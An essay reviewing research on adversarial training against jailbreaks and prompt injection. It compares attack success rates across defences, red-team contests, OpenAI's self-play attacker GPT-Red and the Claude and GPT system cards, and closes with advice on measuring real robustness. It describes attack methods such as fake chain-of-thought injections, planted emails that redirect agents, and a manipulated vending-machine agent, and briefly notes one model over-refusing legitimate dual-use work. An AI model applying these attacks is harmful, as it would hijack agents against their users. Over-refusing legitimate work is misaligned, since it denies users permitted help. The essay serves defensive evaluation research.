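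The share of held-out attacks that got past the filter fell from 54% for the version saved when the attacker's pool had 50 strategies to 26% for the version saved when it had 200. The final share was 49% when the pool stayed at 50 strategies throughout, and 38% when it grew without using feedback from the filter. Further rounds therefore helped against unfamiliar attacks mainly when they added new strategies. The held-out attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted to the filter would probably succeed more than 26% of the time.

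Without strategies from outside sources, DARWIN's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%. An attacker that learns only from its own successes and failures, like most of those in the co-training studies, may miss strategies that are already public.

### Adaptive attacks on trained defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks adjusted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adjusted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Three of the 12 defences work by training the model itself. Circuit Breakers is designed to prevent jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are designed to prevent prompt injection.

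Nasr and colleagues used GRPO to train an attacker against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. In each session, the attacker made five attempts, revising its attack after receiving the defended model's answer and a score. It ran 32 sessions per request. The score drew on the probability that the defended model gave to the harmful text, a number ordinary chatbot users cannot see. The attacker reached an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, although the goal there was only to make the model print a fixed phrase.

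Meta-SecAlign had a published attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's stored attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested it on 80 AgentDojo samples with an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the most promising injections for up to 800 queries. The search succeeded on 96% of the samples. The researchers noticed no strategy in its attacks that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

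These three defences were trained on attacks prepared in advance or found by fairly weak searches, and none was trained over repeated rounds against an attacker that kept learning. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image classifiers, only training that optimises the attacks inside the loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in training. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against training on fixed lists of attacks than against repeated rounds of adversarial training.

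CoDeL's co-trained defender resisted adaptive injections better than Meta-SecAlign. But the attacks in that comparison succeeded against Meta-SecAlign at most 18.9% of the time, so they were probably much weaker than a search that reaches 96%. The comparison does not show how CoDeL's defender would fare against the stronger search.

### Human attackers

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the data company Scale AI had experienced red teamers attack four jailbreak defences built on Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench behaviours. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per behaviour and could talk to the model over several turns. Human reviewers and GPT-4o checked the successes.

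The developers of CYGNET, one of the four defences, had reported an ASR of 0% for automated attacks, but the human red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of behaviours. Against the other three defences, the red teamers' ASR was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR, a Circuit Breakers model, but the red teamers broke CYGNET more often.

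About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one turn, whereas all six automated attacks used a single message. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of human ingenuity from that of a longer conversation, and Li and colleagues caution against treating it as a like-for-like comparison. They suggest the defences failed partly because developers had trained them mostly on short, single-turn exchanges.

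Nasr and colleagues ran a prompt-injection contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of the human lead came from the large number of participants. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, and against some models fewer than 1% worked.

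More recent contests suggest that models have become harder to break. Gray Swan, a security company, has run a public jailbreaking arena since September 2024. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that in the first competition contestants broke some open models within minutes and models from OpenAI and Anthropic usually within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). He said that developers have since made their models substantially more robust, and that attacking them now takes more technical skill. A new contest, which opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, tests agents against prompt injection.

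Fredrikson's company sells this kind of testing to the developers, and he gave no comparable times for current models. The task has also changed from jailbreaking chatbots to hijacking agents, which takes more work to set up however robust the models are. He added that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. A longer time to the first break may therefore partly reflect a shortage of skilled attackers.

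### Training on fresh attacks at every step

Inner-loop methods generate new attacks throughout a single training run, which avoids the weakness of a fixed list of attacks. *MixAT* (2025) compares several of these methods. They all try to make harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely while preserving ordinary answers, but they differ in which attacks the inner search may use.

R2D2 searches for suffixes with GCG, which takes over 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) is much cheaper because it adds a small change δ to the numerical representation of each word, although most of the results correspond to no real text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes similar changes deeper inside the network. MixAT first rewrites a harmful request *x* with persuasion techniques and then perturbs the rewrite, so its set of attacks is

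$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where ℛ(*x*) contains the rewrites and ε limits the size of the change. In some batches, the perturbation starts from the plain request instead.

The table gives results for Zephyr 7B. PAP is the persuasion attack, and the "PAP only" model was trained on persuasive rewrites without any perturbation. The rates all differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests that the test used 40 requests, so small differences mean little. The "At least one attack" column counts a request as a successful jailbreak if any attack in a wider set worked.

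| Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | PAP | At least one attack | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 15% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 12.5% | 55% | 27.5% | 25% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT | 20% | 27.5% | 30% | 30% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| PAP only | 55% | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |

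R2D2 stopped every GCG attack, which it had trained on, but persuasion still worked on 65% of requests. The model trained only on persuasion resisted persuasion but remained vulnerable to GCG. Training on fresh attacks at every step thus gave strong protection against the kinds of attack the search could generate, but much less against others. LAT's middling rates are less impressive than they seem, because this version scored 22.9% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing. Another version retained its knowledge, but for 97.5% of requests, at least one attack succeeded.

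MixAT was by far the most robust, with no successes for PAIR or TAP, neither of which it had trained on. A newer attack, "inpainting", succeeded much more often. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) used it in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. In this attack, a diffusion language model (one that can fill in any missing part of a text) writes prompts that would naturally go with a given harmful answer. On Llama 3 8B and 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, inpainting succeeded 77% of the time against MixAT, 88% against CAT and 94% against LAT. GCG and PAIR succeeded against the same three models at most 15% of the time, so a test limited to those attacks would have made all three look robust. This version of MixAT had also trained on GCG suffixes, but that did not close the gap between inpainting and the other two attacks.

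### Training prompts and real prompts

Hu and colleagues explain these failures by splitting the error of adversarial training into two parts. One comes from failing to find the worst small change to a training prompt. The other comes from training on a finite set of prompts that misses much of what people might naturally write, such as a training request reworded in the past tense or another language. Inner-loop methods mostly reduce the first part.

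To reduce the second, they apply CAT to prompts from the diffusion model, a method they call distributional adversarial training (DAT). They prove that training on such prompts approximates training on real ones:

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{real}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here the two ℛs are the average worst-case losses on real prompts and on the diffusion model's prompts, *M* is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how far the distribution of the diffusion model's prompts is from that of real ones. If *M* is 1 and ε is 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. Measuring ε would require knowing the distribution of real prompts. An attacker also doesn't draw prompts at random from that distribution, and some rare prompts may always work even when the average loss is low.

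In Hu and colleagues' tests, at least one of five attacks succeeded against DAT's Llama model on 36% of behaviours, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best. The comparison unfairly favours DAT, which trained on prompts from the inpainting method that produced the gap. On GCG and PAIR, DAT's attack success rates were 8% each, higher than MixAT's 4% and 3%. The main tests also left out past-tense and translated requests, the examples that motivated DAT. DAT may only have added one more family of attacks to those that training covers.

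Their experiments on the choice of training prompts are more informative. Increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of inpainting attacks from 54% to 22%. But 16 prompts that seldom drew out the harmful answer gave less protection than a single prompt that often did. As in PIPETTE, adding attacks helped only when the defender learned something useful from them.

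When the Llama model was trained on the diffusion prompts without CAT's perturbations, inpainting succeeded 23% of the time. But Best-of-N, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a request, succeeded 88% of the time. Training on natural prompts alone did not correct the first kind of error, so the defender needed both kinds of training.

### New wordings, new strategies and new formats

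A low success rate can fail to carry over to outside attacks for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that the defender may recognise a strategy only in wordings it has seen. Meta-SecAlign seems to have failed mostly in this way, since the search that beat it used familiar strategies. Stored PAIR prompts likewise never worked on CHASE's round 1 defender, but PAIR often succeeded once it could react to the defender's replies. Repeated rounds suit this problem because an attacker that retrains or searches against the current defender will keep rewording attacks that have stopped working.

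Attacks that use a new strategy are a harder test, as R2D2's weakness to persuasion shows. More rounds help against them only if the attacker finds strategies it hasn't used before, and attackers rewarded only for success tend to keep reusing the same ones. Developers can reward the attacker for finding new strategies, as in PIPETTE, or add strategies from outside the training loop, as in DARWIN.

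New wordings are sometimes hard to distinguish from new strategies. Markasserithodi and colleagues found that their defender, trained on PAIR attacks, was weak against AutoDAN, PAP and TAP, which they attribute to how much those attacks differ from PAIR. But TAP is a branching version of the same kind of search, so the defender may have failed against it because of unfamiliar wordings rather than an unfamiliar strategy.

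An attack in a new format might spread the request over several turns, switch to another language or hide the request in an image. An attacker that can write only one English message will never produce a multi-turn jailbreak, however many rounds it trains for. Developers have to widen what the attacker can do, as MTSA's developers did with multi-turn conversations. Dinan and colleagues' offensive-language filter had the same problem when the attacks changed from single messages to replies.

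### Does a higher cost of attack count as a gain?

Defenders can reasonably reply to all these results that any defence can be broken with enough effort, so tests should measure how much effort it takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could hold at all, not how hard it was to break.

Their data nevertheless show that the search needed more queries against defended models. Its first success took a median of 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, the same model after training. Adding PIGuard, a separate detector, raised the median to 93 and lowered the search's ASR from 96% to 64%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 73% to 38%. These medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they understate the number of queries needed where many searches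 failed.

If each query had the same chance of success, medians of 14 and 37 queries would correspond to success rates of about 4.8% and 1.9% per query, a reduction of about 62%. In the same experiments, AgentDojo's stored attacks succeeded 35% of the time against the original model and 5% against Meta-SecAlign, a reduction of 86%. Meta-SecAlign was harder to attack than the original model, but the test with stored attacks overstated the improvement.

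The value of that gain depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. For an attacker whose script can send hundreds of queries unnoticed, the difference between 14 and 37 queries is trivial. Attackers can also practise on a copy of an open model. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that can be broken with a few days of computing on ordinary hardware shouldn't count as secure in the way encryption does.

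Training helps more if the operator can limit attempts, which Li and colleagues suggest exploring in future defences. At the per-query success rates above, an attacker limited to ten tries would succeed 39% of the time against the original model and 17% against the trained one. With 100 tries, the figures would be 99% and 85%, and most of the benefit would be gone.

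## Reports on deployed models hardened release after release

The co-training studies ran their rounds on small models. Large AI companies run a slower version of the same cycle on their products. They attack the current model, train its successor on the attacks that worked, and release the successor, so each release counts as a round. These figures come from much larger models that people use, but each release also changes many things besides the adversarial training. Most of the detailed figures concern prompt injection.

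### Hardening a browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one such round. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent. The attacker could test a draft injection in a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before committing to it. OpenAI hides that reasoning from users, which gave its attacker an advantage over outsiders. In one attack, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

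OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent, concentrating on attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The same update also strengthened the safeguards around the model, and OpenAI gave no success rates for the old or new version, so its account describes the round without showing how much it gained. OpenAI expects to repeat the process indefinitely because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

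### How OpenAI trains GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a more ambitious attacker, GPT-Red, in an announcement and a technical paper. It trains by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defenders learn at the same time. According to the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, each step goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal such as leaking a password.
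2. The attacker tests drafts on the defender, studies the results and submits a final attack.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

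To keep the attacks realistic, the rules let GPT-Red change a single tool response or a few unprotected files, such as one search result or a downloaded report, but not the user's instructions to the agent. The defender is rewarded for finishing its task, to discourage it from avoiding attacks by abandoning the task.

In early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a few strategies, which is the diversity collapse that Tava measured. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths. When an early version trained against nine fixed defenders, some attacks that beat one defender failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each opponent. This is only indirect evidence that the attacks were varied, and OpenAI's other evidence comes from its staff reading sample attacks.

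OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to test whether the attacker needs to learn. It trained defenders against a fixed language model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a self-play attacker. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and finished the most robust on held-out tests. During training, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. The defender's held-out robustness still rose almost continuously, which is evidence against the cycling that game theory allows. Later attackers also did better than earlier ones against both old and new defenders.

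The full GPT-Red run started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. OpenAI calls it the largest safety training run anyone has documented. GPT-Red trained against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already trained previous releases on attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

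### GPT-Red as an attacker

A low success rate for GPT-Red is informative only if GPT-Red is a capable attacker. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest that GPT-Red had not trained on. OpenAI reports in the announcement of *GPT-Red* that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Part of that lead came from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test drafts first. OpenAI adds that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

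GPT-Red also attacked a live product, an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item costing over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red is weaker on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks, on which it has had less training, according to the paper. Human red teamers still find attacks that it misses, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, and OpenAI sometimes gives it an attack devised by a human and asks for every variation.

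### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI divides prompt injections into indirect ones, the kind discussed so far, and direct ones. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions from the company that built the application, for example by getting the model to reveal a PIN it was told to keep secret. A direct injection doesn't have to involve help with anything harmful, so it isn't the same as a jailbreak either.

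The table gives ASRs for GPT-5.6 and, where OpenAI or Anthropic published one, for an earlier model. Each ASR is per attempt, except in the last row, which gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | – | 0.05% |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" direct injections | A related trained attacker | 94.8% (GPT-5.1) | 4.1% |
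| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | GPT-Red | Over 90% (GPT-5) | Under 23% |
| Indirect injections in new scenarios | GPT-Red | – | 3.77% |
| Indirect injections from the 2025 contest | People | – | 0% |
| Indirect injections from a 2026 contest | People | 20.8% (GPT-5.5) | 20.0% |

In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the injected text imitates the notes a model writes while reasoning, so the model mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own conclusion. An early version of GPT-Red found this attack, and an outside team found a very similar one around the same time. The drop from 94.8% to 4.1% shows that training can nearly eliminate a known weakness. It is weaker evidence about unknown weaknesses, because GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the same family of attackers.

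OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, fails one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct benchmark as the company's best production model did four months earlier. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less often with each release. The gains could have been steady or shrinking, so this doesn't settle whether later rounds achieve less.

The results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on which attacks OpenAI includes. For one test, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole sets of tasks and one field, agentic coding. Between 11% and just under 50% of attacks succeeded on these held-out tests, compared with 0.05% of direct injections, although grading errors account for some of the apparent successes.

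OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before training GPT-5.6 on its attacks. GPT-Red could adjust each draft attack to GPT-5.6's responses, but OpenAI reports no result for an attacker retrained against the finished model. Such an attacker could succeed much more often, since the attackers in the Llama series of SEAS regained most or all of their lost success whenever they were retrained. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) comes closer to addressing this problem by comparing adversarially trained models under fixed and adaptive attacks.

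Even a rate of 3.77% can be high for an agent that reads thousands of web pages. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* pointed out that many injections would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 32% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 98% chance in a hundred. Real attempts cluster on the easier targets, so the true figures are probably lower. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 4.7% of single attempts. With independent attempts, the rate would rise to 38% over ten tries and 99% over a hundred, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported 33.6% and 63%.

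### Smaller gains against other attackers

The last row of the table comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model. Anthropic used 1,130 injections from a contest that Gray Swan helped run, choosing ones that worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, the injections succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. So GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with the full GPT-Red, was hardly better than its predecessor on this test.

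There is little reason to think that Anthropic treated GPT-5.6 Sol unfairly, because OpenAI later published an even higher rate for the model, 27.0%, on an expanded version of the benchmark. Anthropic does compete with OpenAI, however, and its test favours attacks that transfer between models, which are likely to be unusually difficult. GPT-5.5 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, and that training may have already provided most of the protection that carries over to human attacks. Or GPT-5.6 may have learned mainly to resist GPT-Red's style of attack. The published results can't separate these explanations.

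The results for Terra and Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6, make the second explanation more plausible. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the ASR in OpenAI's indirect tests was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The order reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark of contest attacks, with 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The gaps in OpenAI's tests are under one percentage point and may be partly noise, but those on the outside benchmark are large.

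The injections from the 2025 contest gave a much better result, with no real successes against GPT-5.6. But they were written for earlier models and were already public in a dataset, so they test whether known attacks still work, not whether the same people could write new ones that succeed against GPT-5.6.

Hardening a model against injections also does not necessarily protect it from jailbreaks. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, a company that evaluates AI systems, in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over several turns. OpenAI's paper and announcement give conflicting accounts of whether GPT-5.2 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. Even the full GPT-Red was trained less on some types of attack, including multi-turn jailbreaks.

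### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the same approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The ASR therefore fell by 94%, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct injections, which leaves almost no room for that test to measure further progress.

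This time the gain carried over to outside attacks but was smaller. Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 injections from its contests, and the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell by 69%, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The two tests count success differently, but this explains little of the gap between the gains. If attempts were independent, the Gray Swan rates would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a cut of 72%.

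These figures are the best evidence against a general rule that hardening yields less with each release. Astra improved on its predecessor by a wide margin on both measures, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had barely improved on GPT-5.5 in Anthropic's test. But Astra is also more capable, its training changed in other ways, and the version Gray Swan tested had safeguards enabled, so adversarial training may explain only part of the improvement.

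GPT-6 Sol, a second model in the same generation, improved much less than Astra. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model matched Astra's 99.99% on direct injections but scored only 97.13% on indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for all three models, GPT-6 Sol failed on indirect injections about 24% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra failed 94% less often. Like the results from the two SEAS series, this suggests that the gain from a round depends heavily on the model being trained.

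OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber-attack jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Its system card describes two further tests. One uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of them from an attacker that supplied no training data. In the other, attackers converse with the model over several turns and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. OpenAI says that Astra improved on earlier models there too, and that the attackers were quite different from those used in training. This is a stronger design than replaying GPT-Red's own attacks because it holds out the attacker as well as the prompts.

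The fixed set of prompts exaggerates the improvement, as OpenAI partly acknowledges, because attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of possible attacks, and their failures are independent. On a test made only of attacks that beat the older model, the older model would have an ASR of 100% and the newer one 10%, although they are equally robust. Some attacks work on both models, so the effect is usually smaller than in this example, but it always favours the newer model.

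### Claude from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic publishes figures for several models on the same tests. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt for prompt injections and, in brackets, the number of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeded. All the models reasoned before acting and had no external filters.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
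|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.45% (8) | 0.31% (7) | 0.56% (13) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.82% (4) | 2.25% (4) | 0.54% (1) |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 29.7% (71) | 0.93% (9) | 3.70% (11) |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate per attempt fell by about 90% in all three settings. In coding, it fell by 92%, but the number of scenarios that an attacker could break with 200 tries fell by only 43%, from 23 to 13, so about a third of the scenarios can still be broken.

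Anthropic describes these as tests against adaptive attackers, but in the coding test it used a Gray Swan attack tool that had adapted to earlier models, not the new ones. This probably exaggerates the new models' lead over Opus 4.8. On the Gray Swan contest injections, Opus 5 reduced the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%, a 64% reduction. For Anthropic's models, as for OpenAI's, the improvement was therefore smaller against human contest attacks than against an automated attacker.

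Anthropic's models do not improve steadily either. Sonnet 5 resisted browser injections better than Opus 5. Mythos 5, whose model class Anthropic calls more capable than Sonnet 5, did almost as badly there as Opus 4.8, although it was among the best in coding. Hardening a model in one setting evidently does not always protect it in another, and an average over settings would have hidden the browser problem.

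Opus 5 became more robust without refusing more coding work. In a cybersecurity coding test, it completed 99.82% of legitimate or dual-use requests, the same as Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 completed 91.55%. In the Sonnet 5 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model over-refuses such tasks more than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, although it also refuses malicious ones much more reliably. OpenAI reports that training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks did not affect its ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

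### Other changes between releases

In the academic studies, one round usually differs from the next only in its attacks and the training on them. A new production model may also have a different base model, new training data and better reasoning, any of which could change how it handles a suspicious instruction. None of the companies has published a version of a release without only the adversarial training, so outsiders can't isolate its effect. The drop in the success rate of fake chain-of-thought attacks is the easiest to credit to adversarial training, because OpenAI trained specifically against them and the drop was so large.

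Changing how much a model reasons can affect its attack success rate (ASR) as much as a new release does. Turning off extended reasoning raised Opus 4.8's ASR from 7.03% to 17.44% in the coding test but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser test. Two companies could therefore report opposite trends for the same pair of models by choosing different settings.

External filters have a still larger effect. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which check the material the model reads and the actions it is about to take, Opus 4.8's ASR in the browser test fell from 31.5% to 0.08% without retraining. Such filters protect users whatever the cause of the model's weakness, but they also mean that a product's ASR can fall sharply while the model inside it stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an extreme case, in which the two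 names refer to a single model with different safeguards. OpenAI also changed its filters for GPT-5.6 and Astra, although it ran its main jailbreak tests without them.

Companies also replace their tests. Anthropic retired one prompt-injection benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI dropped two for the same reason. These replacements break the series of scores that would show whether gains are shrinking. Opus 4.5's 33.6% over ten attempts and Opus 5's 2.0% over 15 come from different Gray Swan benchmarks, so the difference doesn't measure progress between the two models. Updating a benchmark can also change a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the first version of the newer benchmark and 27.0% after Gray Swan added attacks from a later contest.

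The companies choose which of these results to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat tests that use a private attacker such as GPT-Red. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that applies its own tests to models from many developers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attacks succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models did nearly as well, and an open model from Nvidia was the most vulnerable at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself, though it also sells testing to developers. If it keeps old models in the tracker, outsiders will be able to compare releases on equal terms, but the attacks will still have to change. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers have begun to use long, code-like passages that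 models treat as genuine instructions.

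## How to tell a real gain from a fit to the current attacks

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the model became more robust in general, or that it learned mainly to resist GPT-Red's style of attack. Any developer who relies on the training loop's own attacker to measure robustness faces the same ambiguity. A few extra tests can resolve most of this ambiguity if the developer keeps the models from each round and has a budget for attacking them.

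### An invented case

Suppose developers run three rounds of co-training and measure the ASR per attempt after each one. They then train a separate attacker from scratch against each of the three defenders, with the same budget each time. The table shows two possible results.

| Attacker | Round 1 defender | Round 2 defender | Round 3 defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own attacker | 50% | 25% | 10% |
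| Fresh attackers, if the defender has only fitted the loop's attacker | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Fresh attackers, if the gain is real | 50% | 30% | 15% |

The success rate of the loop's attacker fell by 80% between rounds 1 and 3. If the fresh attackers' success rate falls only from 50% to 45%, the defender has learned to resist one attacker's patterns, and a new attacker can break it almost as easily as before. If their rate falls to 15%, most of the gain is real against models of the same size, training method and budget. People, larger models or attacks in another format might still succeed much more often.

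A flat curve is just as ambiguous, because it can mean either that the defender is secure or that the attacker has stopped improving. Suppose the loop's ASR stays at 0.3% from round 4 to round 8. At that rate, about 95% of GRPO groups of 16 attacks contain no success and so give the attacker no training signal. The attacker therefore keeps writing the same failing attacks, and the curve stays flat whatever weaknesses remain. If fresh attackers reach 40% ASR against all five defenders from those rounds, the defenders were insecure throughout.

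### Fix the measurement before training

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it validly. They liken a mismatch to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one. Comparing rounds of adversarial training requires keeping the same definition of success, the same harmful requests, and the same attacker access and number of tries.

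Similar drops in attack success rate can come from very different methods and tests. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains populations of attackers and defenders together, reports a drop from 36.0% to 4.6%, and MAGIC's developers reported one from 36.5% to 2.3%. MAGIC retrains the model itself, and its figure covers only the disguised harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, with Qwen3Guard as the judge. *Peer Pressure* leaves the model unchanged, trains a separate guard to stand in front of it, and uses all 1,725 test items with a different judge. Its developers warn readers not to compare the two results.

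Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as success. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava set the threshold for lost variety before training and added conditions on the attacker's success and the defender's refusals. At round 8 of one run, the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.754, above the threshold of 0.75, so Tava counted the check as failed. It would have been easy to call that result a success if the threshold had not been fixed. Tava also planned to count any run that broke down as a failure instead of replacing it, so that the published runs would not be only the ones that went well.

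### Keep every attacker and defender

Developers often overwrite each model with the next one. If they save every version, they can test every attacker against every defender. Three rounds give four versions of each, counting the original, which makes 16 pairings.

Each attacker should succeed less often against later defenders. If an old attacker starts succeeding again, the defender has lost robustness it gained in an earlier round, which is the cycling that game theory allows. Against any one defender, later attackers should succeed at least as often as earlier ones. If they don't, the attacker has weakened, and that accounts for part of the falling attack success rate (ASR) in the training loop. Tava checks for this by scoring every attacker against the untrained defender, which never changes, so any change in the score comes from the attacker.

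Cross-evaluation can't reveal a weakness that every attacker in the series fails to exploit. MAGIC's attackers and defenders appeared to have reached an equilibrium, but outside attacks still worked.

### Train a fresh attacker against each defender

A fresh attacker has not spent earlier rounds narrowing its attacks to suit one opponent. To make the comparison fair, developers should start every fresh attacker from the same model and give it the same requests and the same number of queries and training steps. They should train several with different random seeds and report the best result as well as the average, because a real attacker would keep the best.

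Reusing one freshly trained attacker on every defender would take less compute, but the results would be misleading. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained attackers with a method called IHO. The attacker is a diffusion language model with access only to the target's answers. It is trained with DPO over several cycles to favor the prompts that drew the most harmful answers. Attackers trained on weakly defended models did badly against robust ones, and attackers trained on robust models did worse than expected against weak ones. An attacker trained on the round 1 defender could therefore make the round 3 defender look safer than it is.

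Their results also show how much measured robustness can change with a new attacker. The table gives the ASR per behaviour for Llama 3 8B and two hardened versions of it, on 60 behaviours with up to 512 answers each.

| Attack | Original | After LAT | After CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53% | 10% | 2% |
| PAIR, with an enlarged budget | 33% | 5% | 15% |
| IHO, trained on each defender | 73% | 55% | 57% |

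CAT reduced successful attacks by 96% when tested with GCG, but by 22% when tested with an attacker trained against each model. LAT and CAT each harden a model in a single run, so these figures do not describe successive rounds. None of the co-training studies reports testing each of its defenders with an attacker trained against that defender.

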